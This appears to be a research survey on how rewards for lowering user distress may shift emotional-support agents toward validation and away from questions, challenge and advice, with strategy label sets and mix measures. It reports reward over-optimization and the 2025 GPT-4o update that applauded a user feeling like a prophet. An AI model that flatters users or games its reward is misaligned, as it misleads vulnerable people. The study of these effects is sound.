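# How distress-reduction rewards shift the mix of validation, questioning and problem-solving in emotional-support agents

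## Support conversations, helping strategies and training by reward

In an emotional-support conversation, someone tries to ease another person's distress and help with its cause. Friends, volunteers and counsellors hold these conversations, and researchers now build conversational agents, programs that run on language models, to hold them too. Some of these agents learn from a reward that rises when the user feels better by the end of the chat. It is an open question whether this training changes what the agents say, and whether any change is bad for users.

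Suppose a user writes, "I had a huge row with Maya. I rang to borrow her car again and she said I only call when I want something. That's so unfair, and now she won't pick up." A supporter might answer, "That sounds really hurtful, and I can tell the friendship matters to you." This is validation, which covers affirming or reassuring people and putting their feelings into words. The supporter might instead ask, "What happened after she said that?", which is questioning. The supporter might also challenge the user by pointing to the user's own part in the trouble, saying, "You call it unfair, but you did ring to borrow the car, and not for the first time." Or the supporter might go straight to problem-solving and suggest texting a short apology that evening.

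All four replies are reasonable, but they would probably have different effects on how the user feels half a minute later. They might also have different effects on how things stand with Maya a week later, and perhaps rank in a different order. An utterance's support strategy is what it does for the other person, and the strategy mix is the share of a supporter's utterances that goes to each strategy.

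### From Hill's helping skills to the ESConv corpus

Much of this vocabulary comes from counsellor training. *Helping skills: facilitating exploration, insight, and action* (Hill and O'Brien, 1999) sets out a model of helping in the three stages named in its title. Clara Hill, a psychologist at the University of Maryland, has kept those stages through the textbook's fifth edition (2020).

*Training Undergraduate Students to Use Insight Skills* (Hill, Spangler and colleagues, 2014) gives the fullest short account of which helping skills belong to each of three stages. In the exploration stage, the helper builds a relationship and gets the client to tell their story, using open questions, restatements and reflections of feeling. In the insight stage, the helper tries to give the client a new view of the matter through challenges, interpretations and immediacy, which is Hill's term for talk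 about the relationship between helper and client. Challenges address a discrepancy in the client's views or encourage the client to think or feel in a new way. In the action stage, the helper offers information and direct guidance on changes such as learning to relax or reaching a decision.

Open questions appear in all three stages of Hill's model, aimed first at thoughts and feelings, then at insight, then at action. An agent that asked fewer questions would therefore lose something at every stage. Hill and colleagues also teach students not to apply the skills rigidly, so the model doesn't define a correct mix of skills for scoring an agent. They regard the insight skills as the hard ones because these skills require some mastery of exploration. In an earlier study of theirs, undergraduates' confidence rose during training in exploration skills, fell during training in insight skills,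 and was highest after training in action skills.

That difficulty shaped the dataset behind much of the later work on support agents. In *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) adapted Hill's model to build ESConv, a corpus of text chats in which paid crowdworkers took the roles of help-seeker and trained supporter. They kept the exploration and action stages but replaced insight with comforting, which they defined as support through empathy and understanding. They reasoned that insight usually means reinterpreting someone's behaviour and feelings, which is risky when the supporter is inexperienced. They also left out challenging the help-seeker, which they considered too difficult for an average person. The resulting eight labels include questions, reflection of feelings, suggestions, information and a catch-all "others".

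This was a sensible precaution for crowdworkers standing in for friends and relatives. But ESConv has no separate label for challenge, so an agent could stop challenging people altogether and anyone counting strategies with those labels would miss it. This matters because the corpus is influential. *Before and After ChatGPT* (2026), a review of the field, counted 330 citations of it by June 2025.

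Liu and colleagues required supporters to pass a tutorial that taught the stages and strategies with a quiz question for each, and 425 of 5,449 applicants passed. Before a chat, the help-seeker chose a problem and an emotion from short lists, described the situation, and rated the emotion's intensity from 1 to 5. About three quarters of the chats concerned a current problem, and the rest drew on earlier ones. The supporter had to pick a strategy before writing a message to fit it, so each message's strategy label reflects what its writer meant to do. After every two supporter messages, the help-seeker gave a star rating for helpfulness. At the end, the help-seeker rated the emotion's intensity again, along with the supporter's empathy and relevance.

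In one published chat typical of the format, a student whose school had closed without warning during the pandemic began with a distress intensity of 5. The supporter asked why the student felt frustrated, sympathized and related to the feeling, restated the problem, and later suggested talking to parents or a close friend. By the end of the chat, the student's distress intensity was 2.

Across the published corpus, help-seekers' average rating fell from 4.04 before the chat to 2.14 after it. Some of this large fall may well be real, but selection inflates it, because chats were chosen partly for having gone well. Liu and colleagues collected 2,472 chats, dropped those that were unfinished or very short, and ran the remaining 1,342 through an automatic filter, which 1,053 passed. On the supporter's side, a chat had to meet three of four criteria, one of which was an improvement of at least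 one point in the help-seeker's rating. Chats that didn't relieve the help-seeker were thus more likely to be dropped. Of the chats that passed, 130 had a recorded improvement of less than a point. Liu and colleagues concluded that most of these help-seekers had read the scale backwards, and revised 92% of the cases. The study also had no comparison group of people who simply waited twenty minutes (the average chat took about 23).

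Liu and colleagues write that a conversation is effective if the user's emotional intensity is lower at the end, "or more concretely" if the supporter has identified the problem, comforted the user and provided suggestions. They treat these criteria as equivalent, but a conversation can meet the first without meeting the second. The user who fell out with Maya could leave the chat much calmer without anyone having established what the quarrel was about. An agent's training can use the intensity rating alone, since it is already a number, but it then leaves out the second criterion.

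### Training by reward

Liu and colleagues trained their agents by imitation. A language model learned to predict the human supporters' strategy labels and messages, and in test chats its mix of strategies was very close to theirs. Training by reward differs because the agent has no reference answer to copy.

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains reinforcement learning using a thermostat. The state is the temperature of the room, and the action is turning the heater on or off. The thermostat's policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The reward measures how well the thermostat is doing, and is 1 if the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first the policy is roughly random. Over many rounds of trial and error, the actions that led to reward become more probable, and the thermostat learns to heat the room when it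 is cold.

For a support agent, the state is the conversation so far, the action is the next reply and the policy is the language model itself. The training algorithm samples replies and adjusts the model so that those that lead to above-average rewards become more likely and those that lead to below-average rewards become less likely. If replies of one kind tend to precede higher rewards, the model will produce more of them, without anyone having to instruct it to validate more or ask less.

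Training needs far more practice conversations than developers could decently hold with people in distress, so they often use a simulated user, a second language model that plays the help-seeker and in many set-ups also rates that character's emotional state. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives each simulated user a persona, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After every reply from the agent, the simulated user updates an emotion score between 0 and 100, briefly explains the change, and then writes its next message. The dialogue stops when the simulated user reaches its emotional goal, when the score falls to zero, or after ten turns. The final score, divided by 100, is a terminal reward, meaning one given once per dialogue for the state reached at the end.

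It is also a clear case of a distress-reduction reward, a training signal that rises when the user's measured or simulated distress falls during a conversation. (Wang and colleagues reward the final level rather than the change, but for any given starting mood, a higher final score means a bigger improvement.) *Facilitating Multi-turn Emotional Support Conversation with Positive Emotion Elicitation* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2023), an early study of reward training on ESConv, used a reward that partly measured how much more positive the agent's reply sounded than the user's messages. That part does not qualify, because an agent can raise it by being cheerful, whatever the user feels. The more recent *ESC-Skills* (2026) defines a good response by its emotional effect on the help-seeker.

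A reward can also come from a judge model, a separate language model that scores a reply or a conversation according to written instructions. In the training environment of *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation* (2026), one model plays the help-seeker, and another, with its own private instructions, scores each of the agent's replies before the help-seeker answers. This separation matters for the strategy mix because a judge can give a high mark to a well-aimed question that leaves the user just as upset, if it is instructed to credit good questions. A score based only on the simulated user's mood gives such a question no credit unless the mood improves later.

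Researchers also use simulated users to evaluate finished support agents, and according to *Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models* (2026), this is now the most common evaluation method. By default, Wang and colleagues used the same language model, DeepSeek-V3, to simulate the user in both training and testing. A high test score in such a set-up shows that the agent has learned to please that simulated user, but it is much weaker evidence about how real people would respond.

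The last term to define is the KL penalty, a common remedy for over-optimizing a reward. Any reward only approximates what the developers care about, and Lambert describes how, when training pushes too hard on it, the score usually keeps rising while real quality peaks and then declines. The KL penalty (for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another) subtracts an amount from the reward that grows as the model's output probabilities drift from those it had before reward training. Developers set a weight that determines the size of the penalty. If the original model asked plenty of questions, the penalty reduces the reward for no longer asking them. How well this works depends on the weight, and *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent projects leave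 the penalty out.

### The worry as four premises

Lambert's example of a failed stand-in is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a chat model from OpenAI, that made it so agreeable that it applauded a user who reported feeling like both a god and a prophet. Lambert's explanation is that preference data can give too much weight to being supportive and too little to being accurate. The worry about distress-reduction rewards is that they have a similar but less obvious effect, making an agent soothe where it should sometimes ask, disagree or advise. This worry depends on four premises. The first three together predict a change in behaviour, and the fourth is that the change is harmful.

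1. Validation lowers reported distress sooner, or more reliably, than questions, challenge or suggestions do. In the quarrel with Maya this is easy to believe, since sympathy costs the user nothing and the remark about the car may sting. It is not obvious in general. Liu and colleagues thought that comfort with no impulse to act might fail to improve someone's emotions, and Zhou and colleagues warned that empathy alone keeps a user in a negative cycle. If they are right, a reward for relief could favour suggestions.

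2. The reward passes that difference into training, and nothing in it counts later benefits. "Later" has to mean after the conversation. A terminal reward covers the whole dialogue, so an early question that makes a subsequent reply more apt can share in the credit. Whether the user and Maya ever make up has no influence on it. The length of the dialogue matters too. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a user who needs reassurance at first, then understanding, and only eventually guidance, and a short practice chat may be over before guidance has had time to help.

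3. Agents trained on such a reward therefore shift their mix toward validation and away from questioning, challenge and problem-solving. This is a claim about measured behaviour, and it could fail even if validation does bring the quickest relief, for instance because a strong KL penalty holds the old mix in place or because the simulated user happens to like advice. Wang and colleagues do report a move from a solution-centred to an empathic style, though some of their trained models also became better at crafting solutions.

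4. The shift serves people worse. The comparison has to be with the same agent before reward training, and an agent that used to bury upset people in advice might do them more good by validating more. Evidence of harm would also have to come from something other than the mood rating at the end of the chat, such as whether people understand their situation better afterwards, or whether they go on to do anything about it.

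## Telling the strategies apart and measuring their mix

Whether an agent validates more after training depends partly on what counts as validation. Researchers use different lists of strategies, and "Anyone would feel stung by that" is affirmation on one and reflection on another. The strategies therefore need clear definitions before anyone measures how often an agent uses them, and the quarrel with Maya can provide examples.

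### The strategies and their near misses

Validation has three parts. Affirmation is a positive evaluation of the person's strengths, efforts or actions, as in "It took courage to ring her again." "Maya sounds like a generous friend" doesn't count, because it praises someone else. Reassurance tells the person that a feeling is normal or that things will turn out all right, as in "Anyone would feel stung by that." It is easy to confuse with affirmation, but calling a feeling normal doesn't praise the person. Reflection puts a feeling or an underlying meaning into words, as in "You sound hurt, and worried that you've lost her." "So she said you only call when you want something" isn't reflection, because it repeats what happened and leaves out the feeling.

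That last sentence is a paraphrase because it restates facts. It shows that the supporter has followed the story, but it is not validation as defined in this report. "I see" resembles a paraphrase but isn't one, because it signals attention without restating anything.

In questioning, the agent asks the person to say more or supply facts, as in "How did the call end?" "Have you thought of texting her an apology?" is also phrased as a question, but its purpose is to get the person to send the apology.

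Challenge, such as the remark about borrowing the car, points out a discrepancy, a doubtful belief or the person's own part in the problem. "It wasn't your fault" also tries to change a belief, but toward a more comforting one. Psychologists call this reappraisal: changing how someone thinks about a situation, which changes how they feel about it.

Problem-solving covers suggestions, advice and information meant to change the situation, such as suggesting that the user text Maya an apology. "I'm here if you want to talk" comes close but doesn't count, because it offers company and no plan. Information is harder to classify. The times of the buses to Maya's flat would help the user act, whereas "Most friends make up after a row" is a factual claim that mainly soothes.

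### Four lists of labels

ESConv has eight labels. Affirmation and reassurance, reflection of feelings, and self-disclosure mostly offer comfort, while providing suggestions and information help with the problem. The remaining labels are question, restatement or paraphrasing, and the catch-all "others". Because affirmation and reassurance share a label, the label's count alone doesn't show whether a rise comes from more praise or more soothing.

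*Beyond Reflection* (Inaba, 2026) adapted these labels to KokoroChat, a corpus of 6,589 hour-long Japanese text sessions in which professional counsellors and trainees worked with role-played clients. Each of the 306,495 counsellor utterances has exactly one of eleven tags: open question, closed question, paraphrase, reflection, affirmation, suggest, inform, backchannel (a brief signal of listening), greeting, thanking or other. An utterance that does several things is tagged for the one that matters most in the dialogue as a whole.

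Inaba uses a narrower definition of affirmation than ESConv does. Under Inaba's instructions to the labelling model, an utterance that only validates an emotion, such as "It makes sense that you would feel that way", counts as reflection. Inaba still treats the two affirmation labels as having the same definition when comparing the corpora, but they match only approximately, because Liu and colleagues' definition for ESConv includes reassurance in general.

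Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, drew up a list of ten "tactics" to compare how people and language models answer posts from support-seekers on Reddit. The tactics are emotional expression ("I'm so sorry to hear that"), empowerment, validation, information, paraphrasing, reappraisal, self-disclosure, advice, assistance and questioning. Validation covers only statements that reassure people or treat their feelings as normal or justified. Praising someone's character or abilities counts as empowerment, and naming their feelings or restating the facts counts as paraphrasing. One sentence can contain several tactics.

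For RLVER, Wang and colleagues sorted eleven strategies into five groups. Praise covers the user's qualities, positive thoughts and actions. Deep empathy covers restating the problem with empathy, grasping a hidden intention, and two kinds of self-disclosure, one of which expresses agreement with the user's view. Emotional venting covers expressing willingness to listen and helping the user let out negative feelings. The last two groups are advice provision and problem analysis. No group covers ordinary questions, and the closest strategy is expressing willingness to hear the user's thoughts. Agreement can count as deep empathy, so an agent that took the user's side more often could score as more deeply empathic.

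The table shows where each move would most naturally go.

| Supporter's move | ESConv | KokoroChat | Ten tactics | RLVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praising a strength or effort | affirmation and reassurance | affirmation | empowerment | praise |
| Calling a feeling normal | affirmation and reassurance | reflection | validation | deep empathy (nearest) |
| Naming a feeling | reflection of feelings | reflection | paraphrasing | deep empathy |
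| Restating facts | restatement or paraphrasing | paraphrase | paraphrasing | deep empathy |
| Asking for more | question | open or closed question | questioning | none |
| Challenging | none | none | none | none |
| Suggesting an action | providing suggestions | suggest | advice | advice provision |
| Giving facts | information | inform | information | problem analysis (nearest) |

A reply to the user who fell out with Maya might be, "Anyone would feel stung by that. You sound hurt, and worried that you've lost her. How did the call end?" A coder who labels each sentence using the four sets of definitions would probably get this result.

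| Label set | First sentence | Second sentence | Third sentence | Share under praise or affirmation label | Share under all validating labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESConv | affirmation and reassurance | reflection of feelings | question | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| KokoroChat | reflection | reflection | open question | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Ten tactics | validation | paraphrasing | questioning | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
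| RLVER | deep empathy | deep empathy | none | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

The same reply is one-third, two-thirds or entirely validation, depending on which list of strategies is used. The ten-tactic figure would rise from one-third to two-thirds if the coder counted paraphrasing as validation, but then every bare restatement of facts would count too. The RLVER figure is so high because the total excludes the question. A finding that validation rose under one list may therefore not hold under another, and the lists are hardest to compare on the moves most relevant to concerns about distress-reduction rewards.

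### Whether anyone can count challenges

None of the four lists has a label for challenge, so the label given to the remark about borrowing the car would depend on the list. In ESConv, a coder might choose "information", which includes opinions, or "others", which already holds 18.1% of supporter utterances. KokoroChat's "suggest" tag includes proposing a new perspective that might lead the client to reconsider, so some challenges would be counted with tips on breathing exercises. The closest of the ten tactics is "reappraisal", but its published examples are all consoling, along the lines of "It wasn't your fault." In RLVER, the remark would probably be labeled "problem analysis".

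A fall in reappraisal or problem analysis is weak evidence that an agent challenges people less, because it may only be consoling or diagnosing less. Steady figures are equally weak evidence that it still challenges them. To show a decline, researchers would need to label challenges separately or read the transcripts. They would also need an agent that challenged people before training.

*Simulated Rewards, Skewed Strategies* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a label of this kind. It studies dialogue planners, components that choose a strategy before a language model writes the reply. One experiment added "confrontation" to the available strategies, but as one of four inappropriate for emotional support, along with minimization, interruption and directing. A planner that used it more would count as behaving worse, and a tactful remark about the car isn't obviously confrontation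 in that sense.

### Hard cases

Suggestions often come as questions. In the chat about the closed school, the supporter asked whether the student had thought about talking to parents or a close friend, and this was labelled as providing suggestions. When Liu and colleagues compared the wording of the strategies in ESConv, they found that "have you" was among the phrases most typical of suggestions. Yet Inaba's guidelines class "Have you tried anything?" as an open question. The two decisions are consistent, because the first supporter already has an action in mind, while the second wants to find out what the client has done. Counting question marks will therefore overstate how much an agent explores and miss a shift from real questions to advice phrased as questions.

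Praise for a bad plan is harder to classify. Liu and colleagues print a test chat between one of their trained models and a help-seeker worn out by a friend who drinks almost around the clock. The help-seeker wonders about cutting off contact for a while. "I think it's a great idea!" the model answers, adding that it would do the same. The reply is labelled affirmation and reassurance. A break may well have been sensible here, but the label would be the same if the user planned to stand outside Maya's flat all night until she came out, because strategy labels record the type of response and not whether it was wise. The ten-tactic list would also count the model's statement that it would do the same as advice, since "If I were you I would see a therapist" is one of its examples. An agent that learned to endorse users' plans could therefore look more affirming in one study and more solution-minded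 in another.

A reflection can also carry a challenge, as in "You're furious with her, and I wonder if part of you thinks she had a point." This names a feeling and gently raises the user's own part in the quarrel. A coder allowed one tag per utterance would probably choose reflection. Under the ten tactics, it could count as paraphrasing and perhaps reappraisal. Skilled supporters may prefer to challenge people in this indirect way. If so, coders will most often miss the challenges that are done well and count them as validation.

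### How well annotators agree

Annotators disagree even about easier utterances. Inaba had the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash tag the whole KokoroChat corpus, and two crowdworkers independently tagged 318 utterances from five sessions as a check. Agreement is usually measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.674 between the two workers, and 0.710 and 0.687 between the model and each worker. The model can therefore stand in for a crowdworker about as well as a second crowdworker could. However, agreement does not measure whether crowdworkers are right about what a counsellor was doing, and five sessions is a small sample.

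The errors also differ by tag. The model found every utterance that either worker called affirmation, but on average a worker agreed with only 68% of its affirmation tags. The rest were mostly reflections, paraphrases and thanks. If that rate held across the corpus, the model would count nearly 50% more affirmations than a worker would. This estimate is rough because it rests on about ten affirmations. The model's suggest tags were even less precise, at 58%. Both the workers and the model often confused open and closed questions, but this does not affect studies that merge the two.

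Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, trained an automatic tagger for the ten tactics on 2,518 sentences labelled by one annotator. They tested it on held-out sentences written by people, using F1, which combines the share of true cases a tagger finds with the share of its finds that are correct. The average was 0.80 out of 1, with questioning at 0.94, advice at 0.87 and reappraisal lowest at 0.59. The worry is that questioning and challenge will both shrink. Questioning is among the easiest tactics to measure, but reappraisal, the tactic closest to challenge, is the hardest.

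In ESConv, supporters labelled their own messages. New supporters later reviewed 2,545 utterances, and Liu and colleagues revised the 139 labels that more than three quarters of the reviewers disagreed with. Such a high threshold probably left many arguable labels in place. For example, in the chat about the closed school, "I can see how that would make you frustrated" is labelled "restatement or paraphrasing", although it names a feeling.

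Labelling errors matter less when comparing the same agent before and after training, provided that the annotator makes the same errors both times. But training may change the agent's style and therefore the annotator's errors. If the agent learns to phrase its questions more sympathetically, for instance, the annotator might label some of those questions as reflection. In RLVER, Wang and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 both as the default simulated user and to label the strategies in each turn. Any bias in how DeepSeek-V3 recognises empathy could therefore influence both what the agent learns and how the researchers describe it.

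### Measures of the mix

The simplest measure of the mix is each strategy's share, but a strategy's share of sentences can change when the share of turns containing it does not. Suppose every turn contains one validating sentence and one question before training, and three validating sentences and one question after. Questions fall from 50% to 25% of sentences even though the agent asks as many as before, while the share of turns containing a question stays at 100%.

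Liu and colleagues report shares of utterances, as does Inaba. Gueorguieva and colleagues report the share of replies that contain each tactic, and Zhan and colleagues report the share of turns. Wang and colleagues also describe their frequencies as proportions of turns, but one of them is 6.53, and a proportion cannot exceed 1. The figures may instead be average counts per dialogue, since the dialogues ran to at most ten turns. They can show which strategies became more common, but they can't be read as percentages.

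Shannon entropy summarizes how evenly an agent uses its strategies. If strategy *i* has share *p*ᵢ, the entropy is H = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ, in bits. An even three-way split has an entropy of 1.58 bits. An agent's mix might be 40% validation, 30% questions and 30% problem-solving before training, and 60% validation, 10% questions and 30% problem-solving after. Its entropy would fall from 1.57 to 1.30 bits. But a mix of 30% validation, 10% questions and 60% problem-solving also has an entropy of 1.30, so entropy can show that a mix has narrowed but not whether it has narrowed toward validation.

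Entropy also depends on the unit over which it is computed. Huang and colleagues compute it over whole sets of dialogues, while Zhan and colleagues compute it within a single reply. An agent that only validates in one turn and only asks questions in the next has an entropy of zero within each turn and one bit across the two. Entropy depends on the number of strategies too. Huang and colleagues report 3.26 for one prompted model on emotional support, but ESConv's eight strategies allow at most 3 bits. Either their unified list is longer than ESConv's or they calculated entropy differently, so their values are best compared with one another.

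*Can Large Language Models be Good Emotional Supporter?* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) introduced a measure of preference bias that Huang and colleagues also use. It compares the strategy an agent chose with the one the context called for, and fits a Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for turning the results of pairwise contests into strengths. Suppose an agent reassured 30 times where the human supporter had asked a question, and asked a question 10 times where the human had reassured. Reassurance "wins" 30 to 10, so its strength is three times that of questioning. Scaled to average 1, the strengths are 1.5 and 0.5, and the bias is their standard deviation, 0.5. With 20 errors in each direction, the bias would be zero.

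An agent can thus have a lopsided mix and no preference bias, if the reference answers are lopsided in the same way. It can also have an even mix and still be biased, if the reference answers are lopsided. Huang and colleagues tested GDPZero, a planner that searches possible continuations of the dialogue before choosing a strategy. With GPT-4.1 on emotional support, its bias was 1.20, a little below the 1.38 from simply prompting the model to choose a strategy, but its mix was much narrower, with an entropy of 0.61 against 1.32.

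Zhan and colleagues measure the order of tactics using stickiness, the probability that a tactic appears in a turn given that it appeared in the turn before. If an agent gives advice in turns 1, 2, 3 and 5 of a six-turn chat, two of those four turns are immediately followed by more advice, so the stickiness of advice is 0.5. They found values of 0.50 to 0.56 for three older chat models, including GPT-4, and 0.27 for human supporters.

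Part of that gap comes from the length of the turns. The human supporters wrote about 21 words a turn and used about two of the ten tactics. Two small Qwen models that Zhan and colleagues prompted on the same conversations wrote 70 to 75 words and used about four and a half. If each turn's tactics were drawn at random, with all ten equally likely, stickiness would be about 0.20 for the people and 0.45 for these models. It was actually 0.27 for the people and 0.51 and 0.57 for the models. Zhan and colleagues therefore also report how often a tactic appears when the previous turn lacked it. This rate was far lower than stickiness for the chat models, but the two rates were similar for people, so the models do seem to keep repeating the tactics they just used.

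The last measure compares two whole mixes. Huang and colleagues score their similarity as one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so identical mixes score 1 and mixes with no strategy in common score 0. The divergence is the entropy of the average of the two mixes minus the average of their entropies. For the agent above, the averaged mix is 50%, 20% and 30%, with an entropy of 1.485 bits. The two separate entropies average 1.433 bits, so the divergence is 0.052 and the score is 0.95. The score is this high even though the agent has dropped two-thirds of its questions. Some software returns the square root of the divergence, which would lower the score here to 0.77.

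## The mix before any training on relief

How far reward training can shift an agent's mix depends on the mix it started with. Human supporters are a useful comparison, though not a standard every agent ought to meet.

### Human supporters in ESConv

In ESConv, the crowdworkers giving support validated, asked questions and helped with the problem about equally often. Of their 14,855 utterances, 20.9% are questions, the largest share of any single strategy. Validation (affirmation and reassurance, plus reflection of feelings) makes up 23.9%, and problem-solving (suggestions plus information) makes up 21.7%. The remaining third consists of restatements, self-disclosure and the catch-all "others".

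The mix of strategies changes during a chat. Liu and colleagues found that supporters mostly ask questions at the start and turn to suggestions once they know the situation, while the share of comforting strategies stays fairly constant throughout. To give figures by stage, Kang and colleagues cut ESConv dialogues off after 5 to 15 turns and assigned each supporter reply to the stage whose strategies were most common around it.

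| Strategy (% of utterances) | Whole corpus | Exploration | Comforting | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 20.9 | 24.8 | 10.0 | 7.0 |
| Restatement or paraphrasing | 5.9 | 16.8 | 9.6 | 4.5 |
| Reflection of feelings | 7.8 | 16.8 | 18.3 | 6.3 |
| Self-disclosure | 9.4 | 16.8 | 20.1 | 15.4 |
| Affirmation and reassurance | 16.1 | 7.6 | 24.1 | 21.1 |
| Providing suggestions | 15.6 | 8.4 | 8.5 | 24.4 |
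| Information | 6.1 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 18.5 |
| Others | 18.1 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.8 |

The stage columns probably exaggerate the contrast, because each reply's stage depended on the replies around it and supporters tend to use related strategies close together. Kang and colleagues also kept "others" rare, which raises the remaining shares. Still, the direction matches the change Liu and colleagues saw over time. The length of a chat therefore affects its mix, so a supporter with fixed habits will seem more inquisitive in a chat that stops early than in one that continues to its end.

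ESConv's supporters had learned the three stages from a tutorial, so their mix shows how briefed crowdworkers give support. Other groups can respond quite differently. Gueorguieva and colleagues found that hired writers with a background in psychology talked about their own experiences in 17.2% of their replies to support-seeking Reddit posts, while ordinary Reddit users did so in 68.2%.

### Models that may choose only one strategy

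The first measurements of language models not yet trained on relief suggested that they comforted people far too much. In 2024, Kang and colleagues gave models 4,833 samples from ESConv and had them choose one strategy before writing the next reply. The table groups the eight strategies under validation, questioning and problem-solving.

| Who chose (% of replies) | Validation | Questioning | Problem-solving | Everything else |
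|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESConv's human supporters | 29.9 | 16.6 | 28.0 | 25.5 |
| GPT-4 | 70.2 | 1.4 | 23.5 | 4.9 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 78.4 | 1.4 | 14.2 | 5.9 |
| Llama-2-70B | 43.0 | 19.6 | 17.4 | 20.0 |

Affirmation and reassurance alone made up 60% of GPT-4's choices and 64% of ChatGPT's. Both models almost never asked anything. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, asked slightly more often than the human supporters, so the shortage of questions was not common to all language models even then. (Llama 2 saw two worked examples first and the OpenAI models saw none, which may explain part of the difference.)

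Kang and colleagues also had ChatGPT revise its own replies. Its preference bias rose from 1.38 to 1.60 when it was simply asked to revise, and to 1.53 when it wrote itself feedback first. Over repeated rounds, its preference for the strategies it already favoured grew, while its preference for the neglected ones fell further. A model can thus drift toward its favourite strategies without any reward. *Mitigating Strategy Preference Bias in Emotional Support Conversation via Uncertainty Estimations* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) still reports a considerable preference for particular strategies in later models.

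Some of the surplus comes from the rule that each reply may use only one strategy. In *Emotional Supporters often Use Multiple Strategies in a Single Turn*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that 2,525 of the 13,767 responses by human supporters in ESConv combine several strategies. When they let models combine strategies too, no single strategy dominated. Most models often affirmed, reflected feelings, asked questions and made suggestions. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, asked questions and made suggestions more often than the human supporters did.

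Those figures are counts rather than shares, and the models wrote longer responses than people did, which left room for more of everything. The two studies are consistent if the older models put comfort first and added questions and suggestions when they had space. An agent limited to very short replies may therefore start closer to the lopsided mix Kang and colleagues found.

### Advice and questions in open conversation

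In ordinary use, chatbots respond freely, without having to choose from a list. Zhan and colleagues analysed 322 emotional-support conversations between real users and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Llama-2-70B, containing 1,719 model turns. They compared these with 315 turns by human supporters in 50 conversations between people. Depending on the model, advice appeared in 64% to 89% of model turns, information in 63% to 80%, and questions in 25% to 34%, compared with questions in 42% of the human supporters' turns.

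The models' stickiness was about twice that of people, which makes this worse because they repeated most the tactics they already overused, such as advice. Someone who told such a model about Maya would probably get tips, explain that Maya still wasn't picking up, and get more tips. Users rated the experience in 69 of the conversations, and those whose chatbot repeated tactics more were less willing to use it again. This was the only one of eight such correlations to reach statistical significance, so it is weak evidence that users mind the repetition.

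The models' long turns help explain why they give advice so often. The human supporters used only about two tactics per turn and asked a question in 42% of turns, so questions made up about 21% of their tactics, almost exactly the share in ESConv. If the models used about four and a half tactics per turn, as the small Qwen models did, questions would make up only 6% to 8% of their tactics and advice 14% to 20%, close to the 15.6% of ESConv utterances that are suggestions. On this rough estimate, users get advice in most turns mainly because the models use so many tactics in each one, yet the models still ask questions less often than the human supporters did.

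The comparison is also difficult because the people seeking help were different. Someone typing a problem into ChatGPT may want advice more than someone talking to a person does. The two small Qwen models, still without reward training, allow a fairer comparison because they answered the same help-seekers as the human supporters. Both models were prompted to respond empathically, and a judge model scored every turn from 1 to 5.

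| Average score (1 to 5) | Human supporters | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validating feelings | 1.98 | 3.76 | 3.78 |
| Encouraging elaboration | 1.62 | 1.55 | 1.64 |
| Giving unsolicited advice | 1.93 | 1.99 | 2.01 |

The models and the human supporters were similar in how little they encouraged people to say more and in how much unwanted advice they gave. The large difference was in validation, where the models already scored much higher, though the prompt may have caused some of that lead. These scores measure how well or how strongly a turn does something, so they don't contradict the counts of tactics, but they make the excess of advice look less certain. The same judge gave the human supporters lower empathy scores overall, so they aren't an ideal to copy.

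Both models and people usually give advice when they can reply only once to a written post. In the first study by Gueorguieva and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 gave advice in 89% to 99% of replies, and hired human writers did so in 88.6%. The same models asked questions in at most 11% of replies, which is understandable because they would not receive an answer.

Advice was less common in their second study, which used newer models. It appeared in about 55% of replies from GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 and in 81% of those from Qwen3. Newer models may advise less, but the size of the drop is uncertain because the two studies used different posts, and people labelled the tactics in the first while a language model labelled them in the second.

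### Whether solutions come before feelings

A common complaint is that chatbots go straight to fixing the problem. In a preliminary study reported in *I Don’t Need Solution. I Need Emotional Support*, Son, Lim and colleagues (2026) found that existing models tend to offer repetitive solutions without giving enough consideration to help-seekers’ emotional needs.

The repetition agrees with what Zhan and colleagues measured, but the order is more doubtful. Gueorguieva and colleagues found that model replies usually begin by paraphrasing and validating, sometimes after a phrase such as "I'm so sorry to hear that", before moving on to advice and information. This pattern matched 88% to 92% of the model replies in their first study and 61% of the human ones. Son and colleagues may be objecting instead to how little this early validation accomplishes. If every reply opens with a sentence about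 how hurtful the row with Maya must have been and continues with five tips, the user could reasonably feel that the sympathy was a formality, and more validation of the same kind wouldn't help much.

### The mix moves with the user's distress

Before any training on relief, a model's mix also depends on how upset it takes the user to be. Star, Aquilina and Lin (2026), in *Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation*, cut support-seeking posts from five Reddit communities into fragments and fed them to a model one at a time, as if a user were gradually telling the story. The main audit covers 3,170 turns by a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Another language model gave each turn up to three labels from a list of twelve. Advice appeared in 58.9% of turns. Validation, which here means affirming the user's perspective as reasonable, appeared in 55.7%.

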